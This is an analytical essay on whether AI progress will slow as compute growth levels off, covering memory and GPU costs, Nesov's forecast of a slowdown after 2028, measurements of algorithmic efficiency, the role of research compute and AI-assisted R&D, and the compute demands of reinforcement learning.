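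Memory may limit AI's growth sooner than money does. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies attributes the memory makers' pricing power to tight supply, consolidation into three suppliers, and the effective end of Moore's law in their industry. The end of shrinking matters for AI's growth here because, if memory cells no longer get much smaller, producing more memory takes more factory space, and new factories take years to build.

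Scarcity also affects the price of computing. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a likely reason: demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. A developer who rents can therefore get less computing for each dollar even while the chips on sale improve.

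Larger projects also take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors prefer to see the returns on one step before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay each further increase. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for the delays, Epoch expected it to reach that value around 2035.

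The mechanism is plausible, but how much delay it causes is uncertain. Epoch conceded that the delay per tenfold increase might be only half as long, and that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. OpenAI has not slowed so far, and committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Investors may not be waiting for returns, as Epoch assumed they would, or the long delays may apply only to projects larger than today's.

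### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov combined these considerations into a dated forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong. It starts from the computer systems that developers use for their largest training runs:

| Year | System | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
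| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | – | $770 billion |

The speed of training systems rose about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Training compute grew faster, at fivefold a year, because training runs also got longer. The cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. Nesov extended that rate and judged a $140 billion system "borderline plausible", but thought a $770 billion one probably could not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, budgets would stop growing, and compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would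 take another 22 years, until about 2050.

Nesov expected two other sources of progress to weaken at about the same time. Developers would run short of natural text to train on, because the most compute-efficient model designs need several times more of it than older designs. Training models to reason through problems with checkable answers might mostly draw out abilities they already had. If so, the slower years would also bring less progress for each increase in compute.

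The forecast for 2026 has held up. According to Epoch AI's data centre records, Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and is scheduled to have about a million in November, close to Nesov's figure. The 2028 system would need about 15 million. The largest site Epoch lists for the start of that year, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, so a developer would have to expand very fast during 2028 or train across several sites.

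Commenters on the essay questioned the size of the slowdown. One broke growth down by physical production instead of spending, into chip performance per area, the area of silicon made each year, and the share of that silicon used for one training run. This commenter estimated that compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. Another pointed out that competition could make each system cheaper by cutting Nvidia's profit margins. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. But Nesov later accepted that modest growth in investment could bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

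Benjamin Todd raised a more serious problem with Nesov's assumption that chips would keep improving 1.4-fold a year after spending levelled off. He argued that chip progress takes ever more research, which companies such as Nvidia pay for out of chip sales. If sales stop growing, research budgets stop growing too, and the gains in efficiency could fall to nearly nothing. Spending and chip efficiency would then level off together, and a thousandfold increase might never come.

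Nesov replied that 1.4 was a reference point for thinking about the future, not a confident prediction. He said the price-performance trend had continued even as growth in transistors per chip nearly stopped, and it had always been hard to predict what would keep the trend going. New chip technology also takes many years to reach the market, so investment from the 2020s might still be producing improvements in the 2030s. He agreed that if price-performance stalled as well, the slowdown would be worse than he had described, but he doubted that spending would stop growing completely, because more people would still be adopting AI.

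Todd's objection probably overstates how quickly the gains would end. A flat research budget still pays for research, and according to another reply in the discussion, sales of phone chips might help fund it. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress would fade over some years. The objection still undermines the 20-year figure, which depends on chips improving at the old rate without the growth in sales that has helped pay for those improvements.

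The outcome then depends on whether revenue grows enough to keep budgets rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Early that year, Epoch AI had thought the company's growth might already be slowing, from tenfold to sevenfold a year. The May figure exceeded the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter.

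If a training system lasts four to five years, Nesov's $140 billion system of 2028 would cost roughly $28–35 billion a year, before power and staff. Anthropic already spends that much on compute. The $770 billion system of 2030 would cost roughly $150–190 billion a year, not counting the chips that serve customers. That is three to four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Its revenue would reach that level by 2030 if it grew by about 40% a year, far more slowly than it has so far.

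The companies that build the data centres give less reason for confidence, because their cash flow is still growing only a third as fast as their investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned in February that many businesses were struggling to adopt AI and that investors might cut back sharply if the revenue did not come. By late 2026, AI revenue was high enough to make Nesov's 2028 system look affordable, but not yet high enough to pay for the one he projected for 2030.

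## Studies of algorithmic efficiency

If chips and budgets both levelled off, better algorithms would be the only remaining source of growth in effective compute. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in two ways. In an observational study, they collect results from many published models and estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. This captures all the changes developers made, including unpublished ones, and covers models far too expensive to retrain. But developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In a controlled experiment, researchers train models with and without a particular innovation and hold everything else constant. This isolates the cause of a gain, but only for the innovations they chose to test and at model sizes they can afford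 to train.

### Trends across published models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reran well-known image-recognition networks and counted the training operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The exact figure depends on small choices, such as when AlexNet's designers stopped training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

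Language models improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of them and found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, growing about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold growth a year. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that such estimates are generally too high because the models with the most compute also tend to have the best algorithms. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain since 2012 from about 22,000-fold to about 2,200-fold, which would still mean that efficiency roughly doubled every year.

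Both studies measured performance on a narrow task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the difference between the two predicted the score as well as possible. They then related capability to training compute:

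capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimates of k came from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used a single training recipe. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

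The estimate of yearly gains is very uncertain, with a full range from 1-fold to 50-fold. The first two Llama generations imply gains of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold, a discrepancy that Ho and colleagues could not explain. By the central estimate, if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55. But this assumes that k stays fixed, meaning that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test that.

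### What a low estimate did to Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, an influential 2020 forecast, shows how much the efficiency figure matters. Cotra estimated how much compute training transformative AI would take, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then asked when a developer could afford it. The median answer was around 2050. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time was almost the only measurement available. Cotra doubted it would carry over from image recognition to much harder problems and assumed efficiency would double only every two to three years.

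Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain over ten years. Hernandez and Brown's rate gives 180-fold, and the later rate for language models gives about 20,000-fold. If the language-model rate held for a decade, Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement would end up more than a thousand times too high. At Cotra's assumed rate of efficiency gains, closing that gap would take another four years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and seven if it doubles each year. Using Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged would have removed less than half of the error on a logarithmic scale. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, mainly for other reasons.

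Holloway's argument from Moore's law depends on the same mistaken assumption, that better methods have contributed little to AI progress. Most estimates since 2020 put their contribution above that of better chips, although better methods may have contributed less than chips in very small training runs.

### Experiments that retrain models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. The team included Neil Thompson, who had led the 2020 paper on the limits of deep learning. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then tested how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unfamiliar text.

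Most of the tested components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying their separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so combining results from different papers in this way exaggerates progress. Other innovations, estimated from published work, accounted for less than another factor of ten. All these innovations combined therefore explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

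They found much of the rest by changing the size of the models. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the LSTM's loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 and the Transformer's as C^−0.093. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, and its advantage grows with scale:

advantage of the Transformer ∝ C^0.28

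The advantage was 7.9-fold in the smaller runs, 29-fold in the larger ones, and an estimated 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting earlier advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. All the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to typical 2023 budgets. These two accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

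The extrapolation is long, since the models had at most 29 million parameters and the 2023 compute budget was several orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the data at the small end. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, partly addressed this by training each year's public model recipe on each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

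### Why some gains would stop with compute

Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 77-fold and grows with the training budget raised to the power 0.28. If budgets grow fivefold a year, the advantage grows about 57% a year, reaching 121-fold after one year and 190-fold after two. Someone comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would report this as 57% annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, even if nobody had invented anything since the Transformer. If budgets stopped growing, developers would keep the 77-fold advantage, but it would no longer increase, and this source of progress would fall to zero.

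The measured growth in efficiency therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at twofold.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replied that the bias is probably small in the figures AI companies use, because they compare this year's algorithms with last year's. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 algorithms would have matched what the 2025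 algorithms achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the improvement, a 2.5-fold gain, remains at the smaller scale. Davidson asked companies to publish the real numbers, which would show how much of their progress depends on scale.

The estimates differ less once they are sorted by scale:

| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
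| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models up to 2025 | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation to budgets of 10²² FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Budgets of 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2012–2023 | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Budgets of 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025, if the two gains multiply | 1.9× |

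At a small, fixed compute budget, efficiency has grown between 1.3-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and the low end of that range is no faster than the growth in computing per dollar. These figures may be too low for a world in which compute stopped growing today, because developers would still have budgets of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, where an invention that works only at large scale would help immediately. The sixfold figure is probably too high for that world, since it comes from years when compute was growing rapidly. If efficiency doubled each year and nothing else changed, effective compute would rise a thousandfold in ten years. At the sixfold rate, the same rise would take about four years. In either case, progress would slow a great deal but not stop, as long as researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

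### Compute for experiments

Researchers may not keep finding algorithmic improvements at the same rate, because they need compute to test their ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, under a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

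backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread on the announcement, notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes training after the initial text-prediction stage. Nesov, who forecast the slowdown after 2028, pointed out there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so the fivefold yearly trend is less certain for recent models than it looked. If their compute grew more slowly, algorithms must have contributed more. Anthropic nevertheless spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Modest final training runs leave more of that for experiments and for serving customers.

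How much AI research would suffer without more compute depends on how easily extra researchers can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Extra researchers can make up for missing chips if the elasticity is well above one, but mostly have to wait for chips if it is near zero. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from the staffing and compute of four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted research compute in the ordinary way, but about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Four companies are too few to show which estimate is right. Gundlach and colleagues' result gives some support to the second, because researchers can overlook an innovation whose benefit appears only at large scale unless they test it at that scale.

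Whitfill, with Snodin and Becker, also modeled how a compute slowdown would affect the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from growth in research compute, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they found that agents would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The result depends on their assumption about algorithmic progress, which excludes the possibility that AI systems take over the research and speed it up without a matching increase in chips.

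METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since looked for that effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold if other companies' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions about the causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

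Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the rate with the same compute then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for new improvements becoming harder to find, Cotra estimated that researchers were working roughly ten times faster, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported informally. On this model, more labour can make up for missing compute, but much more of it is needed. The added labour also requires chips, since AI systems supply it.

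Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once research compute is included. In that formula, a fourfold increase in research compute alone raises the rate of progress almost 1.9-fold, although some of the increase only offsets the growing difficulty of the work. METR's comparison with *training* compute does not answer this objection. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a large increase in research compute is plausible.

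Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR studied a company whose compute was growing quickly, where a shortage of compute for experiments would be hard to see. The result is therefore weak evidence about how research would go if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Reinforcement learning

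Developers now also improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this method needs enormous increases in compute. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

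Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning needs to improve a model. On a mathematics contest, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores by about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Earlier research had found that a 100-fold increase in ordinary training improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Ord combined the two results and concluded that a gain comparable to one full GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

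According to Ord, developers could afford the increases because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of total training compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can spend ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Once the share reaches half, as xAI indicated for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, similarly predicts that the length of tasks models can complete, which was growing about tenfold a year, will start growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

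The million-fold figure comes from a few charts of early models on one contest, and a small change in the slope changes it by orders of magnitude. It also leaves out developers' continuing improvements to training tasks, grading and algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given gain, just as they do in ordinary training. Kaplan's figures are harder to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations with reinforcement learning included, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up over the same period. Ord could answer that these models were still making the early gains that take little compute. Testing that would require knowing how much of each training run went to reinforcement learning, which Anthropic has not published.
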